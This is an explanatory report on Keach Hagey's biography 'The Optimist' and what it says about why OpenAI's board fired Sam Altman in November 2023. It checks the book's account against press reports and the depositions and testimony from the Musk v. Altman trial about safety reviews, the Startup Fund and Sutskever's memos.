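# Keach Hagey's "The Optimist" and its account of Sam Altman's 2023 firing from OpenAI

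## The firing of November 2023 and the book that reconstructed it

*The Optimist* (2025), by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, is a biography of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Altman has run OpenAI since 2019, except for five days in November 2023, when its board dismissed him, gave almost no explanation, and took him back after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. In March 2025 the Journal ran an article drawn from the book, "The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI" (hereafter "the excerpt"). In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had followed the affair closely since 2023, called the excerpt "by far the most well-researched and complete piece" on what happened. The newsletter Platformer went further, titling its article on the book *We finally know why Sam Altman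 was fired from OpenAI*.

### A company that its board could decapitate

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, with Altman, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever among its founders. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital, and Microsoft invested $1 billion, the first part of a commitment that grew to $13 billion. The nonprofit's board remained the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities", according to the statement that announced Altman's removal (OpenAI, 2023). Its independent directors held no equity, and their duty to OpenAI's mission came before investors' interests. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits all of humanity. The bylaws also let a majority of directors remove any director without warning or a formal meeting.

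Altman held only a tiny stake and none of the special voting shares that protect many technology founders. He said repeatedly in public that the board could fire him and that this was important.

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman, Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Greg Brockman, the president and board chairman. The other three were outside directors. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI's statement described a board with an independent majority, which was true of the four directors left after the firing, but the outside directors had held only half the seats before it.

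The fullest early chronology is a New York Times report of December 2023, which also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. On 16 November Sutskever and the outside directors voted on a short video call to dismiss Altman. Around noon the next day Altman joined a call from a Las Vegas hotel, expecting only Sutskever, and the directors told him he was fired. They announced publicly that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman quit within hours. On 18 November Altman's supporters set up laptops in his kitchen to lobby for his return, and Murati told the directors that she could no longer do the job. Talks broke down on the evening of the 19th, when the board gave the job to Emmett Shear, a founder of the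 video-streaming service Twitch. Just before midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman. By the next morning more than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter saying they might follow the pair unless the board resigned. The two sides settled late on the 21st, and on the 22nd Altman was chief executive again, but he had no board seat and an independent investigation was still to come. D'Angelo stayed on as a director alongside two newcomers, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

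### Three empty seats

The OpenAI board had nine members at the start of 2023, and the vote to fire Altman probably could not have succeeded if all nine had stayed. Three left that year and were not replaced. *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey*, a chapter-by-chapter summary of the book on Pedro Doria's wiki, gives Hagey's explanation for each departure. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, had a conflict of interest because of his own AI venture. Shivon Zilis left amid concern over her ties to Musk, who was starting a rival lab. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left to run for president.

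Hagey's explanation begins after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when everyone supposedly agreed that the board should add an expert in AI safety. Directors with links to the safety field and to effective altruism (a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, part of which regards human extinction as the most urgent problem) proposed candidates. Altman and Brockman slowed the process and offered names of their own, but the outside directors suspected those people of being personally loyal to Altman, so the seats stayed empty.

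Other reporting supports Hagey's account of the deadlock. In the week after the firing, the New York Times reporters Metz, Mickle and Isaac wrote that the directors had disagreed for months about the vacancies and had been bickering for more than a year. The Times chronology of December 2023 also describes a clash with Altman over who should fill three open seats. It does not mention a plan to add a safety expert, so that part of Hagey's account has less support than the quarrel.

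The three outside seats mattered because a board of six can tie. If Sutskever voted with Altman and Brockman, as he might have been expected to for most of OpenAI's history, neither side could appoint anyone over the other's objection. Removing one outside director would have given Altman's side a majority of three to two. During the crisis, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in a comment, which the programmer Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog, that expelling Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. Gwern was reasoning from outside, and the argument needs Sutskever's vote, which Altman was about to lose. But it explains why the outside directors would treat an attempt to remove one of them as much worse than a personal spat. Once Sutskever changed sides, the outside directors had a majority of four to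 two.

D'Angelo's position on the board came into question, as did Toner's. According to the summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, Altman argued that D'Angelo had an intolerable conflict of interest because Quora ran Poe, which Altman saw as a competitor to ChatGPT. Toner and McCauley disagreed, since Poe mostly gave people access to models that others had built. Brockman then cited a different conflict. Altman promised to discuss the matter with D'Angelo, but the conversation seems to have resolved nothing. Companies have to police such conflicts, and Hoffman had just left over a similar one. But the change of rationale suggested to the outside directors that Altman and Brockman had reached their conclusion before finding a reason for it.

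Mowshowitz considers the vacancies an enormous blunder by Altman. By his count, five of the original nine were loyal to Altman even without Sutskever, and Altman let three of the five go without lining up replacements. That count is a little generous because it has to include Zilis. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reported from the later trial that she was a senior counselor to Musk. She voted for the 2023 contract under which Microsoft invested $10 billion, so she was hardly an opponent of management, but it is far from clear that she would have backed Altman in a fight for his job.

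### What people believed before 2025

OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised the directors to limit what they said publicly about the removal, and they followed the advice too strictly. When Nadella called D'Angelo to ask whether Altman had done anything nefarious, D'Angelo said no and spoke in generalities. On Sunday 19 November the board defended its decision in a statement, quoted in The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith*, which blamed Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency". Employees and investors still had no example to judge by, which left them with other people's theories.

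The most popular explanation was that the firing was a coup by people afraid of AI. Hagey concludes that the board's concerns were not mainly about AI safety, although The Optimist opens with the investor Peter Thiel warning Altman over dinner about the AI doomers in his company. The coup explanation had some basis. Toner moved in effective altruist circles, and Sutskever had come to fear that the technology could wipe out humanity. When an executive told the board that it could not have a duty to let the company die, Toner answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. The Times chronology presented the firing as the climax of a struggle between people alarmed by AI and people with ambitions for it, but the details it reported fit that account rather badly. The directors thought Altman had not told them everything about a chip project he was discussing with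 investors in the Middle East, and he allegedly put words in McCauley's mouth on calls. A director with no views on extinction could object to both. Mowshowitz also rejects the safety story, which he considers a false narrative that Altman's allies spread.

A second theory concerned Q* (pronounced "Q star"), an internal research project on mathematical reasoning. News reports on 22 November suggested that researchers had alerted the board to a breakthrough shortly before the vote, and that the directors acted out of alarm. The mathematics was at grade-school level. Toner, one of the directors, later denied that any technical advance had frightened the board.

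The third explanation was about management. The Washington Post reported in December 2023, in an article by Tiku that Gwern lists under its full headline, that senior employees had described Altman as psychologically abusive and that their complaints were "a major factor" in the decision. Bloomberg's account, printed in The Star as *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), also had senior executives bringing problems to the directors, warily, because they feared what would happen if Altman found out. OpenAI replied that its senior leadership team had unanimously asked for him back. (Both things could be true. People who fear retaliation will sign a letter, and so will people who had complaints but did not want the company to collapse.)

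Bloomberg's sources also said that during the talks over his return, Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views while lobbying for the removal of Toner, who had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic. The directors turned the offer down because they thought an apology for one incident would make it look like the only reason for the firing. OpenAI said that the account of the conversations "significantly differs from Sam's recollection". By Christmas 2023, a careful reader of the business press could have known about the months of distrust, the executives' grievances and the contested story about what McCauley had said, but no director had been willing to describe them on the record.

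Toner did so in May 2024, on a podcast called The TED AI Show. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired in bombshell interview* (Hetzner, 2024) reported her saying that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and, in some cases, engaged in "outright lying to the board". The directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She said Altman always had an innocuous explanation, but eventually all four directors who fired him concluded that they could not believe what he told them. She also said on the podcast that he had not disclosed his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that two executives had come forward with screenshots and spoken of "psychological abuse". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune, which published Hetzner's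 article.

Nearly every general charge in Hagey's case against Altman was therefore public a year before her book. Hagey added the detail needed to test them. Toner had spoken of inaccurate information about safety, and the excerpt gives both the number of product features Altman said a review panel had approved and the smaller number it had actually approved. Hagey also describes how Sutskever and Murati approached the outside directors, in what order, and with which documents, where Toner had only mentioned two executives. Mowshowitz thought the biggest new fact was that the directors had counted on Murati's support, and had kept quiet partly because so much of their information came from her.

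### How Hagey got the story

The book grew out of a profile of Altman that Hagey and a colleague, Berber Jin, wrote for the Journal in the spring of 2023, months before the firing, as the Washington Free Beacon noted in *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*. Norton tells British readers that the biography is based on more than 200 interviews. It tells American readers that Hagey conducted more than 250, including with Altman's family, teachers, co-founders, colleagues and investors, and spent hours with Altman himself. The British edition came out on 20 May 2025, while Kirkus Reviews lists the publication date as 3 June.

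Altman cooperated with Hagey only to a point. At a meeting in New York after his return, he told her he disliked the idea of a biography because it reduces the work of many people to one hero, but he kept talking to her. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Optimist* says he "mostly equivocated" when she pressed him on how OpenAI's turn to profit had fed the arms race it once hoped to prevent. His cooperation makes the book harder to dismiss as the work of his enemies, but he could not confirm its account of the board's deliberations firsthand because the directors had carefully excluded him from them.

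Hagey's sources for the firing are mostly anonymous. The blogger lennxa's *The Real Story Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* quotes her as saying that the excerpt is based on "interviews with dozens of people" who lived through the events. She does not say who supplied which scene. Some other parts of the biography rest on named sources or her own observation. Hagey visited OpenAI's offices and interviewed Altman there, and Kirkus quotes a remark Thiel made to her under his own name about treating Altman as "more of a messiah figure".

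Only a few people could have known about the scenes that matter most for the dispute. In late September 2023, Hagey writes, Sutskever emailed Toner to ask for a call, hesitated at length on the phone, and finally told her, "You should talk to Mira more." Only the two of them were on that call, so the story must come from one of them or from somebody one of them told. The same applies to Murati's conversations with Toner. Al-Sibai reports in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that the directors told Sutskever they had wondered whether he was a spy sent to test their loyalty, which only a handful of people could have known. Mowshowitz, who said he had no private information, guessed that Murati was a source for the excerpt. If he and others who suspected this are right, the excerpt relies on people who had taken part in the case against Altman. They would be well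 informed, but they would also have a stake in how the story was told.

In Musk v. Altman, which a jury in Oakland heard in April and May 2026, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaching their duty to devote the nonprofit's assets solely to its mission. Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, Murati, Toner and McCauley all gave sworn pretrial depositions in 2025. According to TechYes in *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026), parts of these depositions became public before the trial began. Readers can now check scenes that Hagey took from unnamed people against what the participants said under oath.

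## Late 2022 to autumn 2023: the disputed safety reviews and the Startup Fund

Hagey traces the outside directors' distrust of Altman to a series of episodes that began about a year before they fired him. Three concern a safety review that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, and another concerns a venture fund. In the three safety cases, the complaint against Altman is mainly about what he told people or failed to tell them. Microsoft released one model to users without approval, but many retellings say that Altman dodged the safety reviews, which is only loosely true.

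### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board (hereafter "the panel", to distinguish it from the board of directors) was a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft (2023) described how it worked in a paper for the UK AI Safety Summit, weeks before the firing. The two companies set up the review process in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the panel had to review a model before its first release or use in a product. Staff wrote up the risks they found, how they measured them and what they did about them. The write-up could include results from outside evaluators and from testers who deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. Microsoft then ran its own check on the finished product. Microsoft said GPT-4 went through the joint review.

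Microsoft's description leaves out who sat on the panel and what the thresholds were. Without the thresholds, outsiders cannot tell whether a modest upgrade to an approved model needed a new review, and people inside OpenAI seem to have been unsure too. The process was also voluntary. Microsoft pointed out that the companies had started it well before any regulation required it, so skipping a review would have broken a promise but would not have been illegal.

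Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times in June 2024 that the company's safety protocols, including the panel, rarely seemed to slow anything down.

### What the directors heard in winter 2022

In winter 2022, before GPT-4 was public, Altman told the directors that the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This version of Hagey's account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of the excerpt.

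The panel presumably recorded its decisions, so the claim should be easy to check, but nobody seems to have published the records. Toner is the only person Hagey names as having found the discrepancy. She had already made the general charge in her 2024 podcast interview, saying it had happened "on multiple occasions" and left the directors practically unable to judge how well the safety processes worked (Fortune, 2024). Altman does not appear to have answered the specific claim about the three enhancements.

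The complaint is that Altman told the directors three features had passed review when only one had. "Bypassed" is the wrong word for this, because the complaint is not that OpenAI shipped the two unapproved features. Altman may have confused features that were still awaiting a decision with features that had passed. But the directors were responsible for supervising him and depended on executives to tell them what the panel had decided, and these were the features most likely to worry them.

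Toner complains only that the directors had no notice of ChatGPT's launch at the end of that November, not that the launch skipped a review. Altman could fairly say he thought it too minor to bring to the board. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, built on a weaker model than GPT-4, and hardly anyone at the company expected what followed. But OpenAI gave Microsoft, its main investor, a few weeks' notice, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, so it had time to tell its directors too.

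### Microsoft's test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the panel had approved it. Hagey reports that the directors learned of the test from an OpenAI employee, after a long board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), a summary by the Indian outlet Madhyamam of a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, identifies McCauley as the director who was told.

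Microsoft has given several versions of what it was testing. The subject first came up in February 2023, when a New York Times columnist published a disturbing conversation with the new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes hostile replies that a chatbot of the same name gave a user in November 2022. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing "a chat feature based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. That may well be accurate about 2020, when GPT-4 did not exist, but it leaves open which model was running two years later.

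The second version was a flat denial. Kokotajlo told the New York Times in June 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, and that people had told him Microsoft lacked the panel's approval. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, replied that the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, he said, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. (Microsoft had told the British government that the joint panel's processes went back to 2021. Perhaps the body changed its name or form, but both statements have some joint review in place by early 2023.)

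Madhyamam reports that, after the New Yorker's April 2026 article, Microsoft reversed its position and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Kokotajlo, who was passing on what colleagues had told him, was right that the model was GPT-4.

That confirmation concerns which model Microsoft used. The evidence that approval was missing comes from elsewhere, and some of it was given under oath in May 2026. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified for Musk's side on 7 May that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the panel had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell said the model did not pose a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Her worry makes sense even if the test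 did no harm, because the purpose of a review is to find out whether a model is dangerous, and the companies could not justify skipping it on the grounds that the model was probably fine. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own AI company, which is a reasonable point against Musk but has no bearing on what happened in India.

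The jury watched parts of McCauley's video deposition the same day. Piedmont Exedra reported that she sorted the directors' worries about Altman into "buckets" that included resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns from OpenAI's senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She also questioned whether the nonprofit's board was really overseeing the company, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise a great deal. Her testimony supports Hagey's account of the directors' state of mind, though Campbell is the better witness on the test.

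"Bypassed" does fit here, but it was Microsoft that bypassed the panel. Mowshowitz writes that Altman "allowed" the launch, which goes further than the evidence. According to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker's account, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. These claims are somewhat hard to reconcile, because somebody at OpenAI must have known enough to object. Perhaps the advice came from below the leadership, or before Microsoft had made a decision.

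Whether Altman knew about the test before the board met matters because he could only withhold what he knew. If he knew, he sat through a long meeting with the directors without telling them that OpenAI's largest investor had broken the companies' joint safety procedure. If he did not, an ordinary employee had learned of the breach before the chief executive, which is a different failure in how he ran the company. Hagey's account implies that he knew. He probably did, since the news had already reached someone willing to tell a director about it, but the public evidence does not prove it.

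How much harm the test did is also in dispute. Mowshowitz calls it far from trivial. He argues that the results entered the training data of later models, so deploying Sydney plausibly had permanent effects on every AI that followed. This seems a stretch for the Indian test, since the public launch in February 2023 put vastly more Sydney transcripts on the internet and would have gone ahead without the test. Kokotajlo's more practical complaint was that the panel learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling the chatbot out more widely. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, told the New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

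### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster, cheaper version of GPT-4, on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the firing. Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the panel. Al-Sibai describes a Slack screenshot of this claim, which was included in Sutskever's memos. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, who said he had not told Altman that.

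Murati has since repeated the substance of this under oath. In the video deposition that the jury saw on 6 May 2026, a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department. "No," she said. She described a "misalignment" between Kwon's account and Altman's, and said that, to be safe, she made sure the model went through the panel. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) is the fullest report of this part of her testimony.

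According to Murati's testimony, GPT-4 Turbo did go through the safety board's review, although quite a few people have written or argued as if it didn't. A year before she testified, Mowshowitz thought "the decision not to go through the safety board" was defensible and objected only to the lie about the lawyers. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reported Murati's "No" but not her next step, so readers could easily conclude that OpenAI had skipped the review.

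The jury heard the same mistake. Musk's side had hired David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofit governance. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. That was a reasonable answer to a hypothetical, but the jury had heard Murati contradict half of Molo's premise the day before.

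The other half, the false statement, is better supported, though not conclusively. Murati had two incompatible accounts and believed Kwon's, so her "No" is evidence of what she concluded, not independent proof of what any lawyer told Altman. Altman could have spoken to somebody else in the legal department, or treated a loose remark as a ruling. It was sensible to ask whether Turbo needed its own review, since the panel had already reviewed GPT-4 and Turbo was a variant of it. But he attributed a definite decision to the legal department, and its head did not recognise it. Kwon's own testimony would carry more weight than Murati's report of what he said.

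Altman's intent matters less for understanding how OpenAI worked. The review process held because Murati checked with Kwon, the general counsel. If she had taken Altman at his word, the model would probably have gone out without a review, on the authority of a legal opinion that Kwon said he had not given. Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related" and gave the episode as an example of how he made her job harder.

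### Who owned the OpenAI Startup Fund

The last grievance in this group concerned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young AI companies. Its $175 million came from Microsoft and other outside partners, not from OpenAI. Altman legally owned the fund, although its name suggested that OpenAI did.

In a venture fund, outside investors supply nearly all the money and a general partner decides where it goes, normally in return for an annual fee and about a fifth of the profits. Altman's ownership therefore gave him control of the fund rather than $175 million of his own. It also meant that OpenAI's own investors had no claim on the fund's profits. Hagey reports that in summer 2023 one of the directors learned by chance that the profits were not going to those investors. The directors asked about it and got answers they considered evasive before they established that Altman was the owner.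 Al-Sibai's summary describes "months of obfuscation" before they found this out, but it cannot have been many months, because Sutskever called Toner in late September, after the discovery.

Altman told the directors that the arrangement was temporary, that he had made it for tax reasons, and that he did not benefit from it. He may be right that he did not profit. None of the accounts of the firing offers evidence that he made money from the fund, and a general partner can waive the fee and the share of profits. Even without them, running such a fund brings influence, because whoever runs it chooses which founders get money and a connection to OpenAI, and Altman was also a prolific investor on his own account. Nobody has shown that he abused that influence.

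Altman's explanation does not excuse his failure to tell the board. According to Toner, as Fortune relayed her account, he claimed throughout to have no financial interest in OpenAI. The directors could not assess a conflict of interest they did not know about, whether or not he was making money from it. If there was a good tax reason to put the fund in his name, he could have explained it to them briefly at the time. He and Brockman seem to have taken other people's conflicts seriously, judging by how they pursued D'Angelo over Quora's chatbot business.

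The directors also deserve some criticism. OpenAI announced the fund publicly in 2021, and they apparently went about two years without asking who owned it.

The arrangement ended in April 2024, five months after the firing, when Altman gave up control of the fund, according to Fortune. The trial seems to have added little about the fund. Press reports of the testimony about Altman's removal cover safety reviews and his honesty with colleagues far more than the fund.

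Al-Sibai treats the discovery about the fund as the root cause of the firing. That is probably too strong, since Toner had caught the discrepancy over the GPT-4 enhancements well before then. But the fund gave the outside directors a concrete reason to be angry in the summer of 2023. Shortly afterward, Sutskever, who had his own reasons for wanting Altman gone, decided to find out their views.

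## Autumn 2023: Murati's and Sutskever's evidence, the vote and the reversal

Sutskever hardly knew Toner when he sent her to Murati in late September 2023. He later testified that he had not spoken to Toner or McCauley often that year. Toner's testimony at the trial supports this part of Hagey's sequence of events. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she said the firing started when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman.

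### Two unhappy executives

Murati complained that she could not do her job because Brockman, who reported to her, went directly to Altman whenever he disagreed with her. Hagey writes that when Murati raised problems like this with Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board.

Murati had been unhappy for at least a year. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list of grievances dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently gave to Altman. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos and churn, and that she did not want to hear about his concerns from others. She also objected that he would tell her a team was failing and say in the same conversation that he didn't really know what was going on there. When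 a lawyer asked her under oath whether Altman had been candid with her by autumn 2023, she answered "Not always". Harrison Dupré reports that she also said he had undermined her and set executives against one another.

The story about the HR meetings is harder to judge. A chief executive might sensibly want a witness when meeting a deputy who has made a formal complaint. If the witness stopped attending once Murati promised not to go to the board, that looks much more like pressure, but the evidence for the timing seems to be Murati's own account.

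Sutskever's grievance was about who ran research. According to Hagey, Altman promised him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, that each could set the company's research direction, and the confusion wasted months of work. Sutskever testified about this on 1 October 2025, in a deposition that a reader later posted in plain text as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He said Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he perceived that as lying, but Sutskever's own lawyer objected before he could answer.

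An executive who avoids an argument by letting two people each believe they have won is misleading at least one of them, though plenty of weak managers do this without planning to deceive anyone. Sutskever also had a personal interest, since Altman was giving away Sutskever's authority.

Mowshowitz, summarising the excerpt, dates Sutskever's search for a replacement to this dispute. In the deposition, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for "at least a year", which puts the idea in autumn 2022 or earlier. He rejected the word "planning" because removing Altman was not feasible for most of that time. A lawyer read him Hagey's sentence saying that he had been waiting for the board's dynamics to allow Altman to be replaced, and he confirmed it. He said he had been waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures of 2023 created that majority.

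*Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (Reuters, 2026) gives a stronger version of Sutskever's trial testimony. His deposition supports a year of thinking about Altman's removal but not a year of collecting proof, because he said in it that he put the evidence together after the outside directors asked for it.

### What Altman said McCauley had said

In October 2023 Toner published the paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. According to Hagey, Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave the board because of it. McCauley had not said this. Hagey treats this as the most egregious of the alleged lies, and Mowshowitz thinks it would have justified the firing by itself.

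The voting arithmetic helps explain why. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever held three of the board's six seats and needed one more vote to remove a director. If Sutskever believed that McCauley agreed, he would have thought they had that vote and that Toner's departure was more or less settled.

Sutskever testified that he found Toner's paper a strange thing for a director to write and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He had discussed her removal with Altman and "at least at one point" had expressed support. By Hagey's dates, he had already spoken to Toner by phone about Altman's conduct. He may have thought both Toner and Altman had behaved badly, or he may have been telling Altman what he wanted to hear. Either way, Altman had some reason to think he was close to a majority for removing her.

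The outside directors had already seen similar behavior from Altman. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes Toner's deposition, in which she said that when Altman and Brockman tried to remove D'Angelo in April 2023, she came to think they were "searching for an excuse" because he had become a more active overseer. She also said Altman had proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Will Hurd's presidential campaign while still expecting Hurd to return to the board. Altman dropped the idea after the three outside directors objected. Toner said the proposal showed "total disregard for the board's independence".

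The directors took the McCauley story seriously. Part-time directors who live in different cities depend on the chief executive for much of what they know, including what their colleagues think. An executive who misreports one director to another can make it look as if a majority agrees when it doesn't. McCauley also knew better than anyone whether she had said what Altman attributed to her, so the directors could check this allegation without asking any of his staff. A milder reading is that McCauley criticised the paper and Altman exaggerated. But in her deposition she answered "Yes" when a lawyer asked whether Altman's misrepresentation of her was among the incidents behind the firing.

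### The memos

Sutskever wrote his memos because the outside directors wanted stronger evidence than his opinion. After he told them what he thought of Altman, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever then wrote a 52-page document about Altman, which opened by accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He wrote a separate memo criticising Brockman. He thought the board should dismiss Altman.

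TBPN's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a digest of the excerpt, repeats Hagey's detail that Sutskever sent PDFs to Toner through Gmail's self-destructing email. Sutskever confirmed the disappearing email, though he said he sent the Altman memo to all three outside directors. He was afraid of a leak, and he kept the memo from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

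In April 2026 the New Yorker reported a longer set of documents. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026) gives the magazine's figure as roughly 70 pages, drawn from Slack messages, HR records and other material. The totals probably differ because the 52 pages concern Altman alone, while the New Yorker counted memos about Altman and Brockman together. That would leave about 18 pages for Brockman, though nobody has confirmed this. At the deposition, Musk's lawyers complained that they had never received the Brockman memo, and Sutskever's lawyer replied that they had never asked for it.

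Hagey's description of the documents therefore holds up well. She wrote that the screenshots came largely from Murati, and Sutskever testified that "most or all" of them did. He also testified that he had not spoken to Hagey for the article, so her account of his first call with Toner must have come from Toner or from someone whom one of them had told.

### How much of the case came from Murati

The deposition did more to weaken the memos as evidence. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the Altman memo section by section, asking Sutskever how he knew each claim and whether he had checked it.

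| Allegation in the memo | How Sutskever knew | What he did to check |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would run | First-hand, at least for what Altman told him | He described no check |
| Altman would neither accept nor reject Dario Amodei's demands to run all research and have Brockman fired | He was a party to the dispute, but lacked precise knowledge of the demands | He described no check |
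| Altman misreported the legal department's view of GPT-4 Turbo | Screenshots from Murati | Did not ask Jason Kwon, the lawyer concerned |
| The start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, relaying a conversation with the executive Brad Lightcap | Did not ask Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Did not ask Brockman |
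| Altman set Daniela Amodei against Murati | Murati | He described no check |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati gave him feedback | Murati, with a screenshot of her review of him | Did not ask Diane Yoon, who had attended their meetings |

(Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are brother and sister, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, so the two episodes involving them were already old in 2023.)

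Asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me." He had "fully believed" Murati. The memo suggested that the directors talk to several employees, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had. He also admitted that he had mistakenly thought he knew whether Altman wanted GPT-4 Turbo to go through the safety review. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

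This is a serious weakness, because a reader of the memo could have taken it for the findings of two senior witnesses when most of the items Eddy asked about came from one of them. The worst part is the rumours about Y Combinator and Stripe, which concerned other companies and reached the directors at second or third hand. A phone call to the right person might have settled either of them. Murati's accounts of what Altman did to her are much better evidence, since she was there and has repeated the main points under oath.

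But the directors had other evidence. Heath reproduces an exchange in which a lawyer put six incidents to McCauley, and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision:

- Altman's foot-dragging over a safety expert for the board
- his claim about the three GPT-4 enhancements
- his silence about the test in India
- his failure to announce ChatGPT to the board
- his statement about McCauley herself
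- his statement about the lawyers and GPT-4 Turbo

Only the GPT-4 Turbo item on the list came from Murati's screenshots. The directors had found out about the enhancements, the Indian test and ChatGPT without her. D'Angelo had first raised questions about the Startup Fund, which is not on the list, after other guests at a dinner asked him how it worked. Removing Murati's evidence would weaken the complaints about management far more than the complaint that Altman misled his board.

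McCauley's answers are weaker evidence than if she had recalled the six incidents unprompted. The lawyer described the incidents and she mostly said yes. The list follows Hagey's article so closely that the lawyer may have worked from it. Musk's lawyers had made the article an exhibit at Sutskever's deposition.

Complaints from Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Murati, the chief technology officer, moved the board from worry to action. Toner testified that their concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Fortune (2026) reports that she said at the trial that there was "no one single cause", and that the directors had discussed "a pattern of behavior" in Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. From the two executives' complaints, the directors would have learned that Altman treated his own executives much as he treated the board.

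### A vote without an explanation

On 16 November Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. Sutskever later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors could have spent another week talking to Kwon, Lightcap and Yoon, but each conversation would have raised the chance that Altman found out, and they believed they had just caught him trying to remove one of them. Their fear was reasonable, but because of it they acted with an untested case and no plan for defending it in public.

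The board was counting on Murati to steady the company, and according to Hagey it said so little after the firing partly to avoid exposing her as a source. It did not even tell her why it had fired Altman when it asked her to take over. Mowshowitz finds this baffling, since protecting her as a source was no reason to withhold the explanation from her.

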